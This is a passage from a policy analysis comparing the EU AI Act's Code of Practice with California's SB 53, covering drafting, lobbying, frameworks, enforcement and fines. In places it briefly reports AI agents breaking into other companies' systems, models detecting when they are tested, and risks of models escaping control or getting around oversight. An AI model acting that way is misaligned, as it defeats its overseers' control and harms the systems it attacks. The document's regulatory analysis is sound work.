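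### What a company gains by following the Code

European law usually leaves this kind of detail to technical standards, but Soder and Prović point out that the standards bodies can take years to write one. Article 56 of the Act provides a faster route, which leads from the legal duty to a company's signature in five steps:

1. Articles 53 and 55 impose the duties.
2. Article 56 tells the AI Office to get a code of practice drawn up that covers those duties.
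3. Public authorities assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both found the Code adequate on August 1, 2025.
4. A provider that follows the code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.
5. A provider that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

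Relying on a code gives a provider weaker legal protection than meeting a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. A provider that meets one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must start by assuming that it has met the legal duties the standard covers. The Code creates no such presumption. Suppose a provider carries out every evaluation in the Code but misses a danger that better testing would have found. If those evaluations came from a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to overcome the presumption before finding a breach. Because they come from the Code, the provider only has good evidence that it tried to comply.

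Following the Code still gives a company useful evidence of compliance. Soder and Prović describe the Code as more or less a compliance manual that also indicates how the Commission will interpret the Act. They expect companies that choose another method to face closer scrutiny. Under Article 101, the Commission must also consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

Signatories also got a year of leniency. Verfassungsblog reported that if a signatory did not fully carry out its commitments in that first year, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it comply. This leniency meant less because the Commission could not fine any model provider until August 2026.

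### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Article 56 originally also gave the Commission a stronger power, which was to approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union", according to the old wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission would have done this through an implementing act, a measure it adopts under an existing law after a committee of member states has examined the draft.

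In June 2025, two supporters of a strict Code, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission could use this power to adopt the Code, perhaps in a more rigorous version, without any company's signature. The Code would then be the official benchmark, and even companies that had refused to sign would have to comply with it. That probably overstates the power, since Article 53 let providers prove compliance by other means, but general validity would have made the Code much harder to ignore.

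The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed this power by replacing the relevant paragraph of Article 56 with one that does not mention approval or general validity. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before enforcement began. The new paragraph also reduces the AI Board's role. The Board used to assess codes together with the AI Office, but now the Commission assesses them after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

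The Omnibus did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the fines in Article 101. Article 53 still requires a provider that does not adhere to an "approved" code to prove compliance by other means, but Article 56 no longer has a procedure for approving one. A published finding that the Code is adequate presumably counts as approval now, though a company that refused to sign could contest that.

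If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it can still replace it with common rules of its own, for which it takes full responsibility. It can no longer extend the existing Code to the whole market.

### Who wrote the Code

In July 2024, the AI Office invited people to take part in drawing up the code, and it held the opening meeting online on September 30. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the text. The participants split into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the others on risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. After each draft, participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an official account from March 2025.

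The chairs published drafts in November 2024, on December 19 and on March 11, 2025. The final version was due in May but came out on July 10.

Published counts of participants differ because they measure different things. The Commission's "nearly 1000" counts the eligible people and organisations that answered its invitation, many of them professional bodies. Soder and Prović count over 1,000 participants, including governments, who contributed through workshops and written feedback. Verfassungsblog reports more than 1,400 stakeholders for the whole process but does not explain how it reached that total. A separate consultation on general-purpose AI drew more than 430 responses.

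None of these numbers measures influence, because a charity that sent in one comment counts the same as a developer whose lawyers attended every session. From October 2024, the chairs also held separate workshops for model providers in each drafting round, because providers were the "main addressees" of the Code. The Commission announced the workshops openly, and they make some sense, since the chairs needed to know what developers could do. But they gave the companies another chance to shape each draft.

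### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright help providers meet Article 53. The longest chapter, on safety and security, deals with Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk.

Before releasing such a model, a developer must have a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must then identify the risks that the model may pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

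For each of the four listed risks, the developer sets tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the current model has not reached. The developer decides in advance which risks it will accept. It tests the model at planned points in development, compares the results with its criteria, and allows a safety margin for error. If the risk is too high, the developer must either add safeguards until the risk is acceptable or stop.

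Around the time of release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report with the results and its reasons for releasing the model. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to make a first report on serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

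Most of these steps resemble those in company frameworks and the Seoul commitments. Soder and Prović see the Code mainly as a way to give legal weight to norms on which companies and governments had already converged. The Code differs from those earlier documents mostly in its precision and in what the regulator gets to see.

| Part of the chapter | What companies had already promised or done | What the Code adds |
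|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Promised at Seoul; leading developers had one | An unredacted copy for the AI Office and a yearly review |
| Risk tiers | Thresholds, often without numbers | Measurable tiers for four named risks |
| Model report | Public reports on new models, of varying quality | A report to the regulator that justifies the release |
| Outside evaluation | An explanation of how outsiders take part, "if at all" | A requirement, with two exceptions |
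| Incident reports | General promises to share information | Reports to the regulator within fixed periods |

Outside evaluation is probably the biggest step beyond the earlier promises, and Verfassungsblog calls it controversial. The tiers matter too. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged four developers to adopt measurable thresholds, and three of them had signed the Code a year earlier.

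In one respect, the Code requires less than the Seoul commitments did. At Seoul, the companies promised to publish their frameworks. Under the Code, they need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore learn less than it did under the voluntary system, even though the regulator learns more.

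Parts of the chapter are also vague. It requires safeguards that match the state of the art, but Soder and Prović note that it doesn't specify which ones. *EU AI Act*, a client guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. This gives companies some room to decide what counts, and a five-day limit does little if a company can decide that an incident isn't reportable.

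The larger gap is that each provider writes its own acceptance criteria. Two companies could find their models equally capable of helping with a biological weapon, and one could release its model while the other held back, with both following their own frameworks. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness. In Europe, however, Article 55 requires a provider to reduce systemic risks whatever its own framework allows, so the Commission could find that a company followed its framework and still broke the law because the framework was too lax.

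This could matter for the companies' retreat from their pledges to pause, because Article 55 makes no exception for competitive pressure. If Anthropic ever relied on its weakened pause pledge for a model on the European market, it would have to persuade the Commission that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Whether American companies weakened the text

Nemitz and Oueslati made the most direct accusation ten days before the final text came out. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version, and that these companies were pressing for a weaker Code. Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission. Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigns for strict enforcement of the Act. Their article gives no example of a clause that changed as a result.

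At least two changes between drafts reduced what companies had to do. Soder and Prović found that earlier drafts contained protections for whistleblowers, while the final text only refers to the existing EU whistleblower directive. They think the directive probably would not protect employees outside the EU, and most of the people who build these models work in the United States. The loss matters because the Code relies heavily on what companies report about themselves, and an employee who knows that a report is false is one of the few checks on it.

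The other change concerned large-scale discrimination. The early drafts listed it among the systemic risks for providers to assess, but the third draft moved it to an optional list, and it is not among the four risks that every provider must assess under the final Code. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports the complaint that the drafting weakened protections for fundamental rights.

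The timing of these changes only partly fits the accusation. The discrimination risk became optional in March 2025, months before Nemitz and Oueslati complained about exclusive access. The whistleblower protections disappeared between the March draft and the July text, which does fit, but the timing does not show who asked for the change or why the chairs agreed to it. They may have decided to leave whistleblowing to the directive.

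The Commission had defended the separate workshops before this dispute, on the grounds that the Code was addressed to providers and that the AI Office made the discussions transparent. This is a fair answer about the workshops, but it doesn't address the later claim that a few companies saw a text that other participants could not see.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, is more sympathetic. It calls the process transparent and inclusive and thinks other governments can learn from it. It also reports that some people who praised the openness found the pace and the technical knowledge required to be barriers. These barriers seem a likelier source of unequal influence than secret meetings. A small organisation with two weeks to comment on a long technical draft is at a disadvantage against a company with a policy department, even if both get the draft on the same day. Chatham House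 wants the AI Office to help the drafters publish a report on how they worked that also covers which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies.

Defenders of the Code can also point out that the companies did not get everything they wanted. The Code kept outside evaluation, Meta rejected the final text, and a Google executive warned that it could slow AI development in Europe. The complaints are weak evidence, though, because a company that expects to lobby again has good reason to complain even about a text it finds acceptable. Nemitz and Oueslati describe a habit of calling new rules unworkable and then complying, as Google did with requests to remove search results under European privacy law.

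On this evidence, the companies clearly had better access than other participants, but the claim that they hollowed out the safety chapter is overstated. The chapter kept its structure, and the known losses were peripheral.

A voluntary code also gives companies leverage even when nobody behaves improperly. Nemitz and Oueslati observe that some EU officials came to measure success by whether large companies signed, which let companies win concessions by threatening not to. The Omnibus probably strengthened that threat for future revisions. Before the Omnibus, the Commission could respond by saying it would give the Code general validity. Now it would have to declare the Code inadequate and write its own rules, which takes more work and more political courage.

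### Who signed and what happens to those who did not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign. A separate European code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories.

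A Verfassungsblog post had questioned whether companies could choose among the chapters. Article 56 suggests that a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may commit to the Article 53 duties alone, and it mentions no other form of partial signature. xAI instead accepted the chapter for the most capable models and declined the two that apply more widely, on transparency and copyright, so it has to show by other means that it meets those duties.

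xAI is also a reminder that signing is not the same as complying. The chapter it signed requires the link between thresholds and release decisions that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found missing at the company.

Meta announced in February 2025, before the third draft existed, that it would not sign the Code. Chatham House reports that after the final text came out, Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code went too far and would hold back the most advanced AI in Europe. Meta must still comply with the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati expect a company that does not sign to have to show that its own assessments and safeguards work as well as those in the Code. That could require a long legal and technical justification that signatories would not have to write. They also predict that American courts could treat a refusal to sign as evidence of negligence, but they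 cite no case in which a court has done so.

The AI Office already seems to use the Code as a benchmark for all providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler writes that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His firm represents model providers, so he sees the Office's requests at first hand, but he also has an interest in attracting clients. If he is right, a company can decline to sign the Code but will still have to answer questions based on it. The Code would then be more than voluntary in practice, whatever its legal status, and it would matter more who influenced the text.

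### The power to fine, and its use so far

The duties on model providers had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and, in an extreme case, have it taken off the market.

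Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, for giving misleading information, or for refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office added powers over finished products, such as a frontier developer's chatbot, when the same company or corporate group makes both the product and the underlying model. The AI Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine its records and question staff. It can also accept commitments that the company offers during an investigation and make them legally binding, or reject them as too weak. A company that breaks a binding commitment faces a fine, or daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average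 daily turnover until it complies. A public body thus decides whether a particular company's promise becomes law, which is close to the public approval in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

To support enforcement, the AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission opened a complaints tool, a channel for firms that build on other companies' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool doesn't by itself protect employees from losing their jobs if, for example, they work as engineers in San Francisco.

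The Code's first test came in July 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Soares notes that experts saw the incident as an example of two dangers policymakers had long identified, loss of control and cyberattack. Both are among the four risks the Code lists. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the incident.

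Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission also had reason to expect opposition from the US government. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

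The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Some questions concerned safety, including outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

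In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Some of the answers should already have been in the incident reports that the Act requires.

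As of late November, the Commission does not seem to have gone much further than making requests. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups urged it to follow those requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

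Building that capacity will take money and time. Soder and Prović warned in 2025 that enforcement depended on whether the AI Office could acquire enough technical expertise to use its powers. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

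## How California's SB 53 binds a company to its own safety framework

Under SB 53, California officials hold a large developer to limits it has chosen for itself. Unlike the European Commission, they cannot act against a company whose safety framework is too lax. The Legislature chose this design after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let the state judge the danger.

### SB 1047 and the veto

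Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, SB 1047 would have required a developer to have cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the model down completely and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm before training a model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm. An outside auditor would have checked that the developer obeyed the law, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards and updated the list of models covered.

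SB 1047 also prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The state could have argued in court that a release was too dangerous even if the company had fully followed its own safety protocol. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the developer faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

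Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting and wasn't based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

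Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it focused on the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which has the same focus. The two decisions are consistent if he cared mostly about how strict each bill was. A badly chosen size threshold does less damage when a law mainly requires disclosure than when it can block a release.

### What "trust but verify" meant

The California Report by Chayes and colleagues, which Newsom commissioned after the veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know about their models and outsiders check it. The report took no position on any bill.

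Chayes and colleagues draw on the examples of tobacco companies, which suppressed research on the dangers of smoking, and energy companies, which documented the risks of climate change internally while the public debated the issue without that information. They say they don't mean that AI companies share those motives. They note that many developers have published frameworks with thresholds that are supposed to trigger action, but they leave open whether real accountability will follow.

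They also argue that disclosure is limited because even an honest company can disclose only what it knows. They say that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology that is changing so fast, and that outside evaluators are more numerous, come from more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated July 16, quotes this passage at length.

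The evidence of danger had also grown since the veto. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Other research suggested that models can often tell when they are being tested. If so, tests may understate the risk they pose in use.

"Verify" can mean an outside evaluation of whether a model is dangerous or an independent audit of whether the company follows its framework. The report's argument is mostly about evaluation, but the Assembly committee took it as support for audits too. That extension is reasonable because a company has the same conflict of interest whether it evaluates its own models or audits its own compliance.

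### What the Legislature took out

The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the final report appeared, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In July, Wiener agreed to the Assembly committee's request for annual independent audits. The committee accepted that there were too few qualified auditors, so the audits would not start until 2030. By September, legislators had removed the audits and several other provisions, narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly committee.

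| Subject | Draft with the July 16 amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | The developer describes its protocol "in specific detail" | The developer describes how it "approaches" each topic |
| Thresholds | It states its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches each one | It describes its approach to defining and assessing thresholds |
| A model reaches a threshold for the first time | It tells the Attorney General | No separate report |
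| Release of a new model | It publishes its reasons for releasing the model | It publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to who is covered | The Attorney General can make them by regulation | Only the Legislature can make them |

The July draft of SB 53 would have required auditors to check whether a company had complied with its own protocol and to report any part that was too unclear for them to judge. The final law does not require anyone, including the Attorney General, to review a framework and report that it is too vague to enforce.

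The final law lowered the maximum penalty only for the most serious repeat violations. In the July draft, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeat violation that the company committed knowingly and that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The limit for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. For lesser violations the limits were $100,000 or $10,000, and for the most minor ones a first offender had 30 days to fix the problem and pay nothing. The final law has a single limit of $1 million and no grace period, so a company could owe more for a less serious breach than it would have under the July draft.

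The amendments also strengthened a developer's duty to follow its own protocol. The July text required a developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the protocol. The final text adds "comply with", and the penalty clause expressly covers a company that breaks its own framework. A court might have read "implement" to require compliance, but the final text makes that requirement explicit.

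### Who lobbied for what

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Its listed supporters in September included labour unions, the University of California, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, which backed it despite worrying that companies write their own standards. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the list. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI did not register a position under their own names, though trade associations may have spoken for some of them.

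The Secure AI Project told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This made the bill easier to pass, but it also means SB 53 does little to raise standards at the most careful companies. It mainly affects companies that disclose less or might stop disclosing. The California Legislature similarly found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

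Anthropic wrote in a letter that SB 53 would formalise what it and other developers already did, and compared it favourably with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also warned that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Less than six months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 was in force by then but did not prevent this. However, in the letter Anthropic had mostly promised that companies would stay open about what they were doing, and SB 53 does require a company to publish and explain such a change.

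The opponents were mainly trade associations. In July, the Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said planning for speculative harms would divert resources from addressing real ones. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They wanted coverage to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. They also asked for stronger protection of trade secrets and at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

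These groups got part of what they wanted. In July they had objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine which companies the law covered, and legislators removed it. In September they thanked Wiener for changing how detailed frameworks had to be. But they did not get their 60 days, and the size test stayed, though legislators raised its threshold from the July draft's $100 million in annual revenue to $500 million. The committee notes that Anthropic had recently used the $100 million figure in its proposal for a transparency law.

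Industry clearly influenced the text, though the record doesn't show which company or association secured each change. The Assembly passed the final version by 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted it the next day by 29 to 8. When Newsom signed it on September 29, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Which companies and risks the law covers

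Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a model above the law's computing threshold. Computing used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to the model counts toward that threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

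However, the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a model above the threshold and lie about its dangers. It would break SB 53 without facing the law's civil penalty.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

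- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 covers a narrower range of risks than the European Code, which also includes harmful manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. It is also narrower than its July draft, which covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final wording seems to leave out an attack that a human hacker directs with a model's help. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, any fall in share value, and information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

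### What a framework must describe

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
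4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
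10. managing the risks of using models internally, including a model that gets around oversight.

The list is fairly thorough. It covers internal use, which matters because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it, and the voluntary frameworks did not always cover this. But the law sets no limits under any of the ten headings, such as a level of danger at which a company must act, a minimum number of tests or a security standard for model weights. It also does not require a company to use outside evaluators. A company that uses none could apparently comply by saying so, since the Assembly committee understood the bill to require developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

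SB 53 requires a company to follow what it writes in its safety framework. If the framework promises a test before every release, the company must carry out that test, although SB 53 itself requires no testing. A precise promise therefore creates a legal duty, which the company can avoid by leaving the promise out.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

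### Reports, false statements and penalties

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report covers basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in the longer technical document that companies usually publish with a model.

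Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so it would not protect a sincere claim that no competent person would have believed. The exception gives honest scientific mistakes some protection, which seems right because the field's tests are unreliable.

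A large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but a member of the public who finds a violation can complain to the Attorney General.

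### A broken framework, a weakened one and an empty one

Three invented cases show where these duties stop.

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to delay the release of any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work. Its next model has that ability. The testers need another three weeks, but a rival is about to launch, so the company releases the model without waiting. This clearly violates SB 53, because the company failed to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General does not have to prove that the release hurt anyone. Good faith is no defence, because the law's good-faith exception applies only to statements. If the company also claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework, it has probably committed a second violation.

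Violations would be hard to detect because SB 53 provides no auditor and no new power of inspection. The Attorney General would depend largely on what the company publishes and on employees who come forward. The law protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but the September amendments removed contractors from that protection. Outside testers, who would know best if their testing was unfinished, would have to rely on other laws for protection.

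SB 53 probably allows a company to raise a threshold in its framework after tests show that a model has crossed it, and then release the model the next day. The company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change, there is no waiting period, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The public might not see the new threshold until four weeks after the release. However, the transparency report would be due when the model is released, and an attentive reader might notice that the results did not fit the framework still on the company's website.

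A company that changes its framework still breaks the law if it misses the 30-day deadline for publishing the change, or if it publishes a justification that it knows to be false. It must also follow any rule in its existing framework about how to make changes, such as a requirement for board approval. The Attorney General could also argue that the company must comply with its published framework until it publishes the change, although the 30-day allowance suggests that a change can take effect before then.

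SB 53 treats changes to a company's safety framework the same way whether they tighten or loosen it, which is probably the law's most serious flaw. Legislators had a good reason to let companies revise their frameworks quickly, since a threshold based on last year's evidence may be wrong. But they could have let companies tighten their rules immediately and made them wait before relying on looser ones.

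Suppose a company publishes a one-page framework that covers all ten required subjects but says only that senior staff assess dangerous capabilities case by case and apply whatever safeguards they consider appropriate. This would be harder for the Attorney General to challenge than a framework that skipped a subject, which would arguably not comply. The Attorney General could argue that a page of generalities does not meet SB 53's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and that the law tells courts to interpret it liberally. The company could reply that it had described its approach, as the law asks, and that the Legislature removed a requirement for "specific detail" from an earlier draft. The company probably has the better argument unless the document is close to blank.

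A vague framework also contains few definite promises that the company could break. A developer that promises to wait for outside testers takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. Concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to be specific, and the European Code requires measurable tiers from companies that signed its safety chapter. But those companies can show the details to the AI Office in confidence and publish a more general version in California.

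### One promise in four texts

The Seoul promise to set a risk threshold, and to stop if a model cannot stay below it, is a good point of comparison for these instruments.

| Text | Setting a threshold | Stopping | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No promise; companies agree to test for dangerous abilities | No promise | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk | Companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep risk below the thresholds | None |
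| EU Code and AI Act, 2025 | Signatories set measurable tiers and decide in advance what risk they will accept | Signatories add safeguards until the risk is acceptable, or stop | A fine under the AI Act |
| SB 53, 2025 | Large developers describe their approach to thresholds | No duty unless the company's own framework contains one | Up to $1 million per violation |

The European Code requires signatories to do both things companies promised in Seoul, which were to set risk thresholds and to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below them. California's SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it sets thresholds, and does not require it to stop. The closest requirement is a review of risks and safeguards before a release, but a company could find the safeguards inadequate and still release the model if its framework permits it. California can enforce a promise to stop if a company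 makes one, but the leading companies had weakened those promises by the middle of 2026, which left the state with less to enforce.

SB 53 writes other promises into law more fully. Companies agreed at Seoul to publish their frameworks, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish the frameworks themselves, whereas the European Code requires summaries at most. The law also turns the White House promise to report publicly on new models into a duty to publish transparency reports. Its rules on incidents and internal use make part of the promise to share information with governments binding.

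Companies had promised the White House that they would test their models and protect their weights. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches both. It leaves out the promises on watermarks, research on societal risks, and rewards for finding weaknesses, although Chayes and colleagues note that a separate California law deals with watermarks. In general, California made the promises to disclose information mandatory. For promises to take other action, it requires a company to describe what it will do, so the company chooses how far it is bound.

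### What a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe

The maximum fines are also far apart. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide annual revenue, the European limit of 3 percent comes to $600 million, ignoring exchange rates. The Californian limit for one violation is $1,000,000. As a share of the same revenue, that is:

$1,000,000 ÷ $20,000,000,000 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percent

The European maximum is 600 times the Californian one. The company takes in enough revenue to cover the Californian maximum in about 26 minutes and the European maximum in about 11 days. The gap is narrower for a smaller company with $500 million in revenue, where 3 percent is $15 million, or 15 times the Californian limit.

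These figures are maximums, and a regulator may ask for much less. The California total could be higher, though, because SB 53 sets its limit per violation without explaining how to count violations. A company that skips a promised test for five models has arguably committed five violations, but the Attorney General would need 600 violations at the full amount to reach the European figure.

The trade associations called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error. That complaint is fair for a small mistake by a company just above the revenue threshold, although the penalty has to reflect how serious the violation is. A $20 billion company, however, could easily lose more than $1 million from a three-week delay to an important model, so the fine alone would give it little reason to wait for its testers.

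Publicity may deter a company more than the financial penalty. If the Attorney General sued, customers, investors and European regulators would hear that the company had broken a safety promise. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so the state might add claims under other statutes. But SB 53's own penalty clause provides only for money, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a developer to stop.

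## How SB 53 worked in its first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and faced two serious tests that year. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and the state concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. When the Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older, much more general laws.

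### What the companies published to comply

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, sabotage by an AI system, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sets out tiers of capability for these risks and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic said that much of this had evolved from practices it had followed for years, and pointed to its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy.

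Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside the new compliance framework. It said the framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulations, while the policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". On this account, only the framework is binding under SB 53, and it may well be the weaker of the two. The documents cover similar ground, but a company with both has good reason to put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one, because it can break them there without facing SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework.

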